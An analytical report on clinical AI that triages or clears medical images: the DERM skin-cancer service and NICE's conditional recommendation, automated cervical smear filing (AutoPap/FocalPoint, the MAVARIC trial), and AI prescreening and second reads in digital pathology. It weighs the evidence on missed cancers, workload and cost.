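### With and without a dermatologist's check

At some sites, a dermatologist looks at the pictures of every patient DERM marks for discharge, which NHS staff call the second read. The consultancy Unity Insights and the University of Surrey independently evaluated DERM at three hospital services and a community clinic, and sent NICE their main results. DERM marked 31% to 54% of the hospital cases for discharge. Second readers overturned 36% of DERM's discharges, which sent 754 cases for further review. NHS dermatologists then discharged 41% of those cases, also from the pictures. Of the 754 cases, 7 turned out to be cancer.

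These figures imply about 2,100 second reads, or 300 for each cancer found. The second readers of Dutch mammograms described earlier needed about 1,200 reads for each extra cancer, so by that standard the check on DERM is worthwhile. However, the evaluators' summary doesn't give the types of the seven cancers, and finding a basal cell carcinoma late matters much less than finding a melanoma late.

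The case for dropping the check depends on what else dermatologists could do with the time. Skin Analytics told NICE that one in three melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas are in patients on non-urgent pathways, where 441,000 people were waiting in July 2024. Dermatologists might find more cancers by spending that time on these patients than by checking DERM's discharges. No study in the evidence NICE considered measured this trade-off.

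One trust in rural East Anglia dropped the second read in September 2024, after almost three years and nearly 9,000 cases. A clinician there told NICE that DERM had missed four cancers: an early melanoma, two squamous cell carcinomas and a basal cell carcinoma. The trust knew of these misses before or soon after it dropped the second read, so they are little evidence of how safe the service has been since. The trust still reviews DERM's accuracy and investigates each missed cancer.

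The British Association of Dermatologists told NICE that removing the second read needed "substantially more evidence". It wanted data on how accurately AI diagnoses benign lesions, what missed diagnoses cost the NHS, and whether patients would accept a "benign" label or go back to their GP. The association also said AI had huge potential.

The independent evaluators were more favourable. They confirmed the accuracy figures in the company's quarterly reports and found no warning signs about safety, but could not tell whether patients were diagnosed sooner. They had judged DERM mainly on whether it kept cancers on the right pathway, so a melanoma that DERM mislabelled as another cancer could still count as a success.

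The evaluators checked only for discharged patients who came back within six months, and found no sign that second readers had wrongly discharged anyone. A patient with a slow-growing cancer could easily take longer to return. Without a second read, a service relies even more on patients returning for missed cancers to be found, since few people whose lesions are labelled benign will have a biopsy.

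### What happens to 1,000 referrals

A clinician at a trust whose details match those of Chelsea and Westminster gave NICE enough figures to estimate what happens to 1,000 urgent referrals. The trust has used teledermatology since 2017 and added DERM in April 2022. Booking staff send 10% to 15% of patients straight to a face-to-face appointment, and the others come in for photographs. About 24% of the photographed cases can't go through DERM because of the lesion's features or position (under hair or on a nail, for example), and another 1% fail for technical reasons. DERM discharges 37% of cases. The table is based on the assumptions that this 37% is a share of the cases DERM scores and that 12.5% of patients go straight to a face-to-face appointment.

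| Per 1,000 urgent referrals | Everyone seen in person | Teledermatology alone | Teledermatology with DERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographed | 0 | 875 | 875 |
| Scored by DERM | 0 | 0 | 656 |
| Discharged by DERM | 0 | 0 | 243 |
| Read remotely by a dermatologist | 0 | 875 | 632 |
| Urgent face-to-face appointments | 1,000 | 178 | 178 |

The pathway avoids about 820 urgent face-to-face appointments, all because of teledermatology. The share of photographed patients who needed an urgent appointment was about 6% both before and after DERM was introduced. DERM saves 243 remote reads (28%), or 324 if the 37% refers to everyone photographed. It saves none if the trust's own dermatologists do a second read, because a dermatologist then looks at every picture. Skin Analytics also offers second reads by its own dermatologists at £17 each, which moves the work out of the NHS but still uses specialists'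 time.

The trust also reported 13% fewer routine follow-up appointments and 10% fewer biopsies after it introduced DERM, but these are before-and-after figures. A clinician six months into a trial of DERM elsewhere thought biopsies had probably increased, and found it difficult to tell patients they needed no treatment when the AI had rated them high risk.

DERM costs £30 per referral, or about £19,700 for the 656 patients in the table. That is £81 for each remote read it saves. NHS England argued that AI doesn't have to be cheaper than dermatologists when there are too few to hire.

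By the time of the consultation, the trust had put more than 12,000 patients through this pathway and knew of six cancers that DERM had missed, including three melanomas. In the company's national data, 2.4% of lesions were melanomas and DERM missed 5% of those. At the same rates, it would have missed about 11 melanomas among the roughly 9,000 patients it scored at this trust. The trust may have had fewer melanomas or better results than average, but some misses may not have been found. Human readers miss cancers too. The same clinician listed 11 missed or delayed melanomas on the trust's other pathways in eight months, though only as an anecdote and without saying how many patients had gone through them.

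### Darker skin

There is little evidence on how well DERM works on brown or black skin, types 5 and 6 on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale that dermatologists use to classify skin. NICE reports that DERM-003 included no people with black skin, while people with black skin made up 1% of participants in Marsden and colleagues' study.

Skin Analytics replied that DERM had assessed 1,981 lesions on these skin types and caught all 27 cancers. That is encouraging, but with so few cancers, the true sensitivity could still be as low as about 87%. The company also argued that its data reflect the patients who use the service. About 3.5% of people on DERM pathways have skin types 5 or 6, and Black and Asian patients make up 3.3% of urgent referrals nationally. It said that existing care serves these patients badly, because only 49% of Black patients with skin cancer are diagnosed on the urgent pathway,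 compared with 67% of white patients, and that excluding them from DERM would make this inequality worse.

That argument supports offering DERM to people with darker skin, but it doesn't show that a clinician can safely stop checking the result. NICE requires that check, and Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* reports that it affects about 2% to 4% of patients and makes little difference to overall performance. Keeping the check while the data accumulate is therefore little burden.

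Collecting enough data may take less time than the many years several people predicted to NICE. DERM has now assessed more than 250,000 patients, according to *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the earlier proportions still hold, about 8,750 of them had skin types 5 or 6, and about 120 of those had cancer. That would be enough to estimate sensitivity for all skin cancers together to within a few percentage points, but probably not for melanoma alone.

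### Lesions that DERM never scores

DERM's published sensitivity applies only to lesions it can score. According to the company, about 25% of lesions on the urgent pathway are outside DERM's scope, including those on palms, soles, nails and mucous membranes. NICE notes that lesions on palms and soles are more common in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups and carry a higher risk of cancer, so good results on skin types 5 and 6 don't cover some of the lesions that matter most for these patients.

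The British Association of Dermatologists asked NICE to count the cost of caring for everyone DERM excludes. Skin Analytics replied that a dermatologist still assesses these patients remotely. Of nearly 3,000 such cases at Chelsea and Westminster, 90% avoided an urgent face-to-face appointment. Remote assessment addresses the concern about safety, but a service still needs enough dermatologists to read the quarter of photographed cases that DERM excludes, however DERM classifies the others.

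A dermatologist who sees a patient in person can examine the whole body and find a melanoma that the GP didn't notice and nobody photographed. Clinical experts told NICE that a lack of staff currently makes full examinations impractical, and the clinician at the London trust said that teledermatology has the same limitation. Both points are fair, but patients discharged by DERM also lose the chance that a dermatologist will ask to see them.

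### The right comparison

The association also saw a lack of evidence that AI adds anything to a well-run teledermatology service. Skin Analytics replied that DERM comes before teledermatology instead of competing with it, so each patient DERM discharges leaves one fewer case for a dermatologist to review. The company also said that seeing a dermatologist in person is the more relevant comparison, because fewer than half of urgent referrals went through teledermatology.

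The figures from the London trust support the first reply, provided there is no second read. The second reply is less helpful, because a hospital that still sees everyone in person has to set up photography before it can use DERM, and could then get most of the reduction in urgent appointments from teledermatology alone.

DERM's value for money depends heavily on how many healthy patients remote dermatologists already discharge. Estimates of their specificity range from 35% to 84.3%. The higher figure comes from a review of published studies, and Unity Insights and Surrey told NICE that it was incompatible with routine NHS data. If it were right, dermatologists would be discharging about 79% of urgent referrals from pictures alone, and DERM would add much less.

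### NICE's reversal

NICE's *Draft guidance* (August 2024) called for more research before the NHS used DERM at all. After complaints that NICE had not followed its own process, a resolution panel reviewed the committee's reasoning. It found that the committee had accepted that DERM could bring benefits and that services could manage the risks. The panel concluded that this should have led to a conditional recommendation under NICE's rules. NICE changed the outcome on those grounds, but the three main gaps in the evidence remained.

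NHS services can use DERM for three years from May 2025 while the company collects more evidence. NICE requires regular monitoring of DERM's accuracy and a clinician's review for people with black or brown skin. For everyone else, a service may let DERM discharge patients without a clinician's review.

NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) lists the evidence the company must produce before NICE will consider DERM for routine use. The company must measure DERM's effect on GP referrals, face-to-face appointments, biopsies, time to diagnosis and costs, as well as DERM's accuracy on skin types 5 and 6. NICE suggests comparing services with and without DERM, or the same service before and after its introduction. It wants separate results for DERM used with and without a clinician's review. It also suggests tracking how often clinicians disagree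 with DERM over time, which could reveal automation bias.

In March 2026, NICE moved the comparison of DERM's accuracy with teledermatology from essential evidence to supporting evidence. The company could now meet the essential requirements without settling that comparison, which Marsden and colleagues' study, with 67 cancers, had left open.

### The rollout in South East England

According to Stanciuc, 25 NHS trusts already use DERM, and a three-year rollout to all 18 trusts in NHS England's South East region began in autumn 2026. Skin Analytics expects DERM to discharge up to a third of urgent referrals in the region and free 13,500 consultant hours a year, or about 27,000 appointments. In the London example, DERM discharged 24% to 32% of all urgent referrals, so the company's estimate of up to a third is slightly optimistic.

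The estimate of hours also assumes that each discharge saves a half-hour appointment. One commenter on NICE's draft said a dermatologist can assess three times as many patients remotely as in person. If all 27,000 patients would otherwise have been assessed remotely, the saving would be closer to 4,500 hours.

Stanciuc also reports the company's claim that DERM "rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time". If this is its negative predictive value, one in 200 people it discharges has skin cancer. With 27,000 discharges a year, that would be about 135 people, many of whom probably have basal cell carcinoma. Their best chance of a prompt diagnosis is to return if the lesion changes, as they were advised to do.

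Skin Analytics (2026) announced certification of DERM Zero, a version of DERM for photos taken with a standard smartphone and no dermatoscope. The NHS accuracy figures come from pictures taken through a dermatoscope, so DERM Zero needs separate evidence of its accuracy.

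## Filing cervical smear slides without human review

From 1998, laboratories in the United States could let a machine file cervical smears without a person reading them, more than a decade before Scotland began using software to clear retinal photographs. In a smear test, a nurse or doctor collects cells from the cervix. A laboratory puts them on a glass slide, and a trained screener searches the slide under a microscope for abnormal cells. The aim is to find cervical intraepithelial neoplasia (CIN), abnormal tissue that can become cancer. Pathologists grade it from 1 to 3, and doctors treat grade 2 or worse, written CIN2+.

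Reading smear slides is slow, and most slides are normal. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) reports that England screened 3.6 million women in 2008–9 and that about 6.7% had an abnormal result. Screeners took more than five minutes to read a slide, and guidelines limited them to five hours a day at the microscope. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* gives a shortage of screeners, physical strain and the consequences of missed disease as reasons for automation.

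### How AutoPap won approval

AutoPap, made by the American company NeoPath, scanned slides and ranked them by how likely they were to contain abnormal cells. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record dates AutoPap's first approval to September 1995. At that stage, laboratories could use it only to recheck slides that a person had already read.

NeoPath also wanted the machine to pick out slides that nobody would need to read. The FDA's advisers rejected this in September 1996 and asked for more prospective studies, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*. The company then submitted data on about 31,500 slides, and in January 1998 the advisers voted 8–0 in favour, according to The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*.

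Wilbur, Prey and colleagues (1998), in *The AutoPap System for primary screening in cervical cytology*, describe a prospective study of the new use. Laboratories first followed their usual process, in which a screener read every slide and a random 10% got a second check. They then put the same slides through AutoPap. This time, they filed the lowest-ranked slides, about 25% of the total, as normal with no screener reading them. Screeners read the rest and could see the machine's ranking score for each slide. The highest-ranked slides, about 15%, got a second check. Experts settled any disagreements between the two results.

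The AutoPap process found more of the abnormal slides and had better specificity. This gain must have come from the ranking scores or from aiming the second checks at suspicious slides instead of random ones, because, as in AITIC, it can't have come from the cases that nobody read. The experts reviewed only slides on which the two processes disagreed, so the study could not count abnormal slides that both had passed as normal.

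The FDA approved the new use in May 1998. According to its approval record, *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, AutoPap could label up to 25% of slides as needing no further review and had to select at least 15% for a second manual check. Laboratories could not use it on slides they had designated "high risk", a restriction that mattered a great deal in the later English trial.

### The MAVARIC trial

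AutoPap, later renamed FocalPoint, still labels up to a quarter of slides "no further review" and sorts the rest into five ranked groups. An additional workstation guides the screener to ten areas on each ranked slide, and the screener reads the whole slide unless all ten look normal. The rival ThinPrep Imaging System does not rank slides. It shows the screener 22 areas of each one, so a person looks at part of every slide.

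MAVARIC tested both products in one large Manchester laboratory, on samples from 72,837 women. It randomly assigned about a third of the slides to manual reading alone and the rest to two readings. In the second group, one screener read each slide with the machine's help and left no marks on it. The slide then joined those from the first group for manual reading, so manual screeners could not tell which slides already had a result. Care for women in the second group followed the worse of the two readings, so it never depended on the machine-assisted reading alone.

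Among the slides with two readings, 707 came from women who turned out to have CIN2 or worse. Manual reading flagged 660 of these slides and machine-assisted reading flagged 608, so the relative sensitivity of machine-assisted reading was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.95). The trial's summary gives the lower limit as 0.85, which doesn't fit these counts. For CIN3 or worse, the relative sensitivity was 0.95.

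The trial allowed assisted reading to be up to five percentage points less sensitive than manual reading. Kitchener and colleagues estimated the loss at 6.3 points, assuming that manual reading catches 79% of disease, so assisted reading did not meet the trial's standard. Assisted reading led to slightly fewer healthy women having colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix. But about one in five of the extra women sent for colposcopy after manual reading had CIN2+, which the researchers considered well worth the additional examinations.

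Assisted reading cut the first look at a slide from about 5.3 minutes by hand to 1.6 minutes with FocalPoint and 1.3 with the ThinPrep system. The number of slides each screener could read in a day rose by only 60% to 80%, because slides that passed as normal still got a rapid manual check and screeners had other duties.

The loss of sensitivity surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had mostly favoured automation. They summarise an American trial of FocalPoint in which assisted reading caught 85.3% of slides with high-grade changes and manual reading caught 65.7%. That trial checked results against experts' reading of the cells, while MAVARIC used biopsies. Manual reading may also have been stronger in Manchester, where every slide a screener called normal got a rapid second look.

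### Why people missed cells the machine had shown them

The Manchester team re-examined 61 slides from women with CIN2+ that manual reading had flagged but assisted reading had not. In 46 of them, the machine had displayed the abnormal cells and the screener had misjudged or overlooked them. In the other 15, the reviewers found no abnormality in the areas the machine had selected. FocalPoint had labelled six of those 15 slides "no further review".

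Some of the missed cells were at the edge of the displayed area. A screener reading by hand moves across the slide in overlapping steps, so a cell at the edge of one view is nearer the middle of the next. Reviewers also thought cells were harder to judge when screeners saw only a few areas, without the context of the rest of the slide. Staff found the work more monotonous than manual reading, which may have made them less vigilant. Inexperience is a less likely explanation, since disagreements between the two readings were spread evenly over the three years.

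### Disease in the slides marked for no review

FocalPoint's ranking did much better than the assisted reading. The team recovered rankings for 20,882 slides, about 90% of those it had run through the machine. FocalPoint had labelled 4,569 of them (22%) "no further review". These included 10 of the 321 slides from women with CIN2+ (3.1%), whereas a random 22% would have included about 70.

Eight of the 10 were not routine screening samples. Some samples in the trial came from colposcopy clinics or from women having repeat tests after an earlier abnormality. These women are much more likely to have disease. Among non-routine slides, the machine would have filed one case of CIN2+ for every 104 slides left unread. It did better on routine samples, as the table shows.

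| FocalPoint's ranking | Routine slides | Slides from women with CIN2+ | Slides per case of CIN2+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further review | 3,740 | 2 | 1,870 |
| Group 5 (least suspicious of the rest) | 2,910 | 9 | 323 |
| Group 4 | 2,745 | 12 | 229 |
| Group 3 | 2,717 | 20 | 136 |
| Group 2 | 2,708 | 27 | 100 |
| Group 1 (most suspicious) | 2,411 | 152 | 16 |

The machine would have filed 2 of 222 cases, or 0.9%, though with so few misses the true share could be as high as about 3%. The limit of roughly a quarter looks well chosen, because filing group 5 as well would have left 39% of routine slides unread and missed 5% of the cases. The additional slides would have saved only 323 readings per missed case, compared with 1,870 for the first group.

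A quick human check of the filed slides added almost nothing. Screeners gave each one a rapid review, which would have taken roughly 100 hours at FocalPoint's average of about 80 seconds per slide. They called 26 slides abnormal, and the worst disease found in those women was CIN1, which doctors don't usually treat. They missed all four cases of CIN3 or worse, including an early invasive cancer.

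Verification bias affects these counts too, because a woman with a filed slide generally had a colposcopy only if a manual reader had found something. Kitchener and colleagues summarise an Italian study that partly makes up for this by following 30,658 women who had a normal result and came back for another smear. CIN2+ was not significantly more common at the second test among women whose first slide had gone through AutoPap than among those whose first slide a person had read in the usual way.

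### Why the trial advised against adoption

Kitchener and colleagues recommended against automation because the assisted readings, in which a person still looked at each slide, missed too much disease and saved little or no money. Each case of CIN2+ found cost £2,892 with assisted reading and £2,838 without it, since the price of the equipment used up most of the savings in staff time. They judged filing slides without human review separately and much more favourably, concluding that "no further review" deserved further consideration as a way to save staff time.

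Filing alone would have saved less work than assisted reading. Leaving 22% of slides unread lets the same staff handle at most about 28% more slides. Filing would still have saved money, but across all the slides in the trial, reading everything by hand was the better choice for a health service willing to pay £2,500 for each additional case found. The researchers didn't repeat this calculation for routine slides. FocalPoint filed about four times as many of those for each case missed, so the break-even price per additional case would probably be closer to £10,000.

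### Testing for the virus first

Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes virtually all cervical cancer. A screening programme can therefore test each sample for the virus first and examine cells only from women who have it, as the Netherlands now does. Women without the virus get a normal result without anyone looking at their cells, so the HPV test removes far more slides from the screeners' work than AutoPap did.

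Filing slides unread saves much less work and misses more cases per slide filed when the laboratory reads only HPV-positive slides. Suppose 1,000 women attend and 15 have CIN2+, about the rate in MAVARIC. If the HPV test is positive in 100 women, including 14 of the 15, the laboratory reads 100 slides instead of 1,000, and the share with CIN2+ rises from 1.5% to 14%. If a machine can file 22% of slides in either group while missing only 0.9% of cases, it saves 22 readings instead of 220, and misses one case for every 175 slides filed instead of one in about 1,600.

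In practice, a machine might file an even smaller share. In MAVARIC, FocalPoint gave the label "no further review" to only 32 (6%) of the 524 ranked slides that had low-grade changes and came from HPV-positive women. Including slides from HPV-positive women with normal-looking cells would raise that share, but the trial didn't test women with normal-looking cells for HPV. Kitchener and colleagues called for research on filing slides from HPV-positive women.

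The researchers expected vaccinated women to have 60% to 70% less CIN2+, which would lower the risk of missing disease on an unread slide. But in a programme that tests for HPV first, fewer infections also mean fewer slides to read, so automated filing would save less work.

Staff shortages may still justify some automation. In *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology*, Olthof, Kaljouw and colleagues (2024) modelled 198 scenarios for the Dutch programme, varying how well computer-assisted reading detects disease and how much it saves. The savings they considered come from technicians reading faster, so a person would still look at each case.

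### Digital slides and newer AI

Genius, from the company that makes the ThinPrep system, replaces the microscope with a scanned image. According to FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, a slide holds between 5,000 and 100,000 cells, and a neural network picks out the most relevant cells and clusters. The screen shows up to 30 of these beside an image of the whole sample, and the reader can call up another 30. The reader must look through the entire gallery before giving a result, and must go back to the glass slide if the diagnosis is uncertain.

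With Genius, a person sees every case but may look closely at only a few dozen cells. MAVARIC's results are a reason to test this arrangement carefully, because most of the disease missed in its assisted readings was in areas the screener had been shown. But those results can't be used to judge how well Genius works, because Genius uses different software and displays individual cells instead of areas of the slide.

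Pathologists also read every case in a 2025 study of another system, AICyte. One pathologist took an average of 137 seconds per slide with a microscope and 44 with AICyte, according to *Assessment of the efficiency and accuracy of an artificial intelligence assistive system*. The study included only 485 cases, and more than a third had a rare type of abnormality, so the time saved in routine screening could be quite different.

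The case for letting newer AI file slides rests partly on a Chinese study of 0.7 million women, *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* (2020). Cytologists checked the slides that the AI classified as normal and agreed with more than 99% of those results. The researchers suggest that most women with such results would not need a manual reading. But an agreement rate just above 99% would still leave nearly 1,000 disputed slides in every 100,000 that the AI called normal. The importance of those disagreements depends on how many of the women had CIN2+, and the agreement rate doesn't show that.

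Of these systems, only FocalPoint is approved to file slides without human review. The *DEVICE* entry in AccessGUDID, the US register of medical devices, lists a FocalPoint model as still on the market, but does not record how many laboratories use it or whether they leave its lowest-ranked slides unread.

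## Prescreening and second reading in digital pathology

A biopsy is a small piece of solid tissue, unlike a smear, which is a layer of loose cells. Laboratory staff preserve the tissue in formalin, set it in wax and cut it into slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. They mount the slices on glass slides and stain them pink and purple. In a digital laboratory, a scanner then turns each slide into an image that a pathologist reads on a screen. If the pathologist can't make a diagnosis from the image, an extra staining method called immunohistochemistry can pick out particular cells. In the prostate, it shows the basal cells that surround healthy glands and are nearly always missing from cancers.

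AI can read slides before or after the pathologist does. A prescreening system clears slides that look benign, so the pathologist has fewer to read. A second-read system checks cases the pathologist has read and raises an alert if it finds signs of cancer in a case reported as benign.

### A projection from 2019

The best-known estimate for prescreening comes from *Clinical-grade computational pathology using weakly supervised deep learning on whole slide images* (Campanella, Hanna and colleagues, 2019), which projected that pathologists could skip more than 75% of prostate slides without missing any patient with cancer. Leading earlier models had learned from tumours that experts outlined by hand. The team, at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, instead used only the diagnosis in each report as a training label, so it could work with 44,732 slides from 15,187 patients.

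The projection is based on 1,784 test slides from the same hospital, where only about 20% of prostate slides contained cancer. The team doesn't seem to have fixed the cut-off in advance. Detection is also defined per patient, so a man, who typically has around ten slides, counts as detected if the AI flags one of them, even if it clears others that also contain cancer. At the slide level, the model missed six cancers that experts confirmed on review, all very small. On 12,727 slides from other institutions, its AUC was about six percentage points lower. Most of that loss was in specificity, so pathologists there could have skipped fewer slides but would not necessarily have missed more cancers.

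Two of the same researchers helped test a commercial product, Paige Prostate, at an outside laboratory (da Silva, Pereira and colleagues, 2021, *Independent Real-World Application of a Clinical-Grade Automated Prostate Cancer Detection System*). According to the review *Cultivating Clinical Clarity through Computer Vision*, the system missed no patients with cancer and cut the time to diagnosis by 65%. But the test covered only 100 patients (682 slides). Even if all of them had had cancer, the result would be compatible with a true miss rate of 3%.

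### When most cases are abnormal

People usually have a biopsy because a doctor already suspects disease. An AI can therefore clear fewer cases than in screening, and each case it clears is riskier, as with hospital chest X-rays. Only about a third of bowel biopsies, for example, are normal.

*Screening of normal endoscopic large bowel biopsies with interpretable graph learning* (Graham, Minhas and colleagues, 2023) describes IGUANA, a model developed on 5,054 slides from Coventry and tested on 1,537 slides from two other NHS trusts and a Portuguese laboratory. With the threshold set to catch 99% of abnormal slides, it cleared about 55% of normal slides. Of all slides, it cleared 32% in Coventry and 31%, 17% and 13% at the other three sites.

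The table applies the same rates, 99% sensitivity and 55% of normal cases cleared, to breast screening and to bowel biopsies.

| Per 1,000 cases | Breast screening exams | Bowel biopsy slides |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 8 | 667 |
| Normal | 992 | 333 |
| Normal and cleared | 546 | 183 |
| Abnormal and cleared | 0.08 | 6.7 |
| Cleared cases for each miss | about 6,800 | about 28 |

Many of the misses in the bowel would be mild inflammation, on which pathologists often disagree, so one miss in 28 is less alarming than if they were all cancers. It is more worrying that IGUANA missed 29% of slides with lymphocytic colitis and 46% with collagenous colitis, two rarer types of inflammation that doctors can diagnose only under the microscope. If the AI clears such a slide, no other test is likely to correct the mistake. These misses barely affect the overall sensitivity because few of the slides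 had these conditions.

Biopsies from the duodenum, the first part of the small bowel, may include more normal cases that AI could clear. *Duodenal Biopsy Audit* found that 74% of 6,245 biopsies at one centre were normal and about 2.5% showed cancer or precancerous changes. The audit also looked for words on the request form that should send a biopsy to a pathologist whatever the AI's score. Adding this check to a referral rule is sensible because the form may contain a warning that the slide does not.

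The strongest recent evidence on prostate biopsies at specialist hospitals comes from ARTICULATE PRO, a prospective study of Paige Prostate at three English hospitals (Browning, Colling and colleagues, *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, 2026). The study included 1,613 cases, and pathologists reported 1,049 of them with AI. In one phase, pathologists at two hospitals completed 386 reports before they could see the AI's output.

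By itself, the AI rated only 54 of those 386 cases (14%) as benign. Two of the 54 had cancer, and nine had a small group of suspicious glands that fell short of a cancer diagnosis. A laboratory that cleared cases on the AI's rating would have saved little reading and been wrong about one cleared case in five. Pathologists often disagree about such glands, and Browning and colleagues think the study's design may have made its pathologists overcautious. Still, that diagnosis can lead to further monitoring or another biopsy, which a patient could miss if the AI cleared the case.

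Clearing whole cases is even harder because each patient has several slides. If an AI wrongly flags 3% of benign slides, and its errors on each slide are independent, about a quarter of healthy men with ten slides will have at least one flagged. Clearing single slides avoids this problem, but it can make the report less accurate for a man who has cancer. His treatment depends partly on how much of the tissue contains cancer, and the pathologist would underestimate that if the AI had cleared a slide with a second tumour.

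### Fewer extra stains in Utrecht

AI can also reduce the laboratory's work without clearing any cases. Two trials at University Medical Center Utrecht tested whether pathologists who used AI needed fewer extra stains. In both trials, the AI marked suspicious areas but did not decide which cases to stain, and pathologists still ordered the stain for every case they judged negative.

The first, CONFIDENT-B, covered 190 specimens of sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes to which a breast cancer is likely to spread (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024, *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*). The hospital alternated between using AI and not using it every two weeks. The main result was that specimens with metastases had a 32% lower risk of needing the stain when pathologists used AI, but only after adjusting for the size of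 the metastases. Without that adjustment, the reduction was 9% and could easily be due to chance. The trial's counts also imply that pathologists stained more specimens overall with AI (about 85%) than without it (79%), because the AI group happened to contain more specimens free of cancer.

Van Dooijeweert and colleagues estimate that the trial saved about €3,000. They propose to save much more by dropping the stain on nodes that look negative, except in patients who had drug treatment before surgery, for whom even a few stray tumour cells matter. In support, they say that the AI marked 40 of the 41 larger metastases, and that nobody could have seen the other on the ordinary slide because it was in burnt tissue.

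But a pathologist has to act on the marks. Pathologists using the AI missed two of the 14 larger metastases in their group, the one in burnt tissue and one that the AI had outlined only in its lower-suspicion colours. The extra stain revealed both. The pathologists had around ten outlines to check on each slide, most of them false alarms. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Sentinel Lymph Node Metastasis Detection in Cervical Cancer*, a later test on lymph nodes from patients with cervical cancer, reported a median of 128 marks per case. Pathologists are likely to overlook some marks when there are so many, which is a good reason to keep the stain for now.

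The AI seemed to speed up reading, from about six minutes per specimen to less than four. This estimate comes from 27 timings, mostly of one pathologist, who knew that a stain would follow if the slides looked negative.

The second trial, CONFIDENT-P, used Paige on prostate biopsies from 82 patients (Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues, 2025, *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*). Stain use per patient found to have cancer fell by 45% with AI. However, the control group apparently had the stain on every slide from the start, while pathologists with AI looked at the ordinary slides first and ordered stains as needed. A laboratory could get some of that reduction without AI by having pathologists look at the ordinary slides first. Reading time per slide did not differ significantly (139 seconds with AI and 112 without).

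Researchers have so far tested letting AI decide which slides need immunohistochemistry only on past slides. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry*, Blilie, Mulliqi and colleagues (2025) used 510 difficult slides from Norway, France and Switzerland for which pathologists had needed the stain. If laboratories had stained only slides with an AI cancer score above 1%, they would have avoided 44%, 42% and 21% of the stains at the three sites without missing any of the 250 slides with cancer.

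At its default threshold of 50%, the model missed 22 cancer slides, including three with aggressive cancer in crushed tissue. It missed none at 1%, but that was the lowest of several thresholds the team tried on the same slides, so the result needs confirmation on new ones. Even with no misses among 250 cancer slides, the true miss rate could be about 1%. The AI only advises the pathologist, who would order the stain anyway if they strongly suspected cancer. A pathologist would probably have recognised the three aggressive cancers without help.

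### Alerts after the pathologist has finished

Like the Aberdeen check on mammograms, an AI second read comes after a person has read every case, so it can find missed cancers but does not reduce the number of first reads. A patient whose cancer the AI misses is no worse off than without the AI, as long as the pathologist reads as carefully as usual.

Maccabi, a large Israeli health provider, has used Ibex's Galen software this way since 2018. CAP Today's *Pathology informatics selected abstracts* summarises results for 941 prostate cases with 11,429 slides. The software raised 560 alerts for cancer and another 90 for more aggressive disease. Pathologists ordered more slices or stains after 51 of the cancer alerts and asked for a third opinion on two of those 51.

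If a pathologist takes a minute to look at each cancer alert, the alerts add about ten hours per 1,000 cases. For comparison, *Artificial intelligence for advance requesting of immunohistochemistry in diagnostically uncertain prostate biopsies* reports that pathologists took an average of 17.9 minutes to diagnose a prostate case without extra stains, or about 300 hours per 1,000 cases. The added reading time is small, but extra stains cost money and delay the report. The AI in that study orders stains before the pathologist looks at the case, which could shorten the delay, but the stains would still be done.

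The alert rate per case is much lower for breast biopsies than for prostate biopsies, mostly because a breast case has about two slides and a prostate case has 12. *Validation and real-world clinical application of an artificial intelligence algorithm* describes 5,954 breast cases at Maccabi, in which Galen Breast raised alerts on at most 590, or 99 per 1,000. Per 1,000 slides, there were up to 69 alerts for breast and 49 for prostate. Alerts per slide are therefore a better starting point for predicting a laboratory's workload.

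How many missed cancers a second read finds depends on how good the first readers are. In a company poster from 2018, Laifenfeld reports four missed cancers among 136 rechecked prostate cases or samples at three institutes. *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection* reports that at Yale, Paige flagged 34 slides that pathologists had called benign, 1.8% of the total, and found no missed cancer. Two reviewers looked again at the flagged areas, and in about half of them at least one reviewer changed their diagnosis to "atypical". The reviewers knew the AI had called these areas suspicious, which may have influenced them.

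Galen's alerts may be a better use of time than rechecking random slides, which some laboratories do for quality control.

### What changed in ARTICULATE PRO

In the second-read phase of ARTICULATE PRO, 21 of the 386 reports (54 per 1,000) changed after the pathologist saw the AI's output. Nineteen of the changes were to the grade, one added a diagnosis of a tiny low-grade cancer, and one added suspicious glands. Local panels judged that five of the 21 changes (13 per 1,000 reports) might have affected treatment.

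Grade helps to determine whether a man has surgery or radiotherapy, or only regular monitoring. Judging it is much more subjective than judging whether cancer is present. Pathologists and the AI gave the same grade to only 59% of the cancers, about as often as two general pathologists might agree. In another study of Paige, *Influence of artificial intelligence assistance on Gleason grading*, specialists agreed with their own earlier reading in 98.6% of samples about whether there was a tumour, but changed the grade in 16.5% of the samples that had one.

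The changes in ARTICULATE PRO cannot all be credited to the AI, because a second pathologist usually reviewed the case when the AI disagreed with the first. The final grade matched the AI's in only 9 of the 19 grade changes. In two, the AI had suggested a higher grade but the final report gave a lower one. The disagreements prompted useful second opinions, but second opinions on randomly chosen cases might also have changed some grades, and the study did not test this.

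The pathologist might have found even the one newly diagnosed cancer without the AI. They had already noticed the spot and considered ordering a stain, but first reported the case as benign because they expected the AI to flag it.

Under the study's rules, 142 of the 386 cases (37%) went to a second pathologist, about 28 cases for each change that might have affected treatment. The third hospital stopped this phase after 11 cases because the reviews and data entry took too long. A routine service could save time by reviewing only disagreements that might affect treatment.

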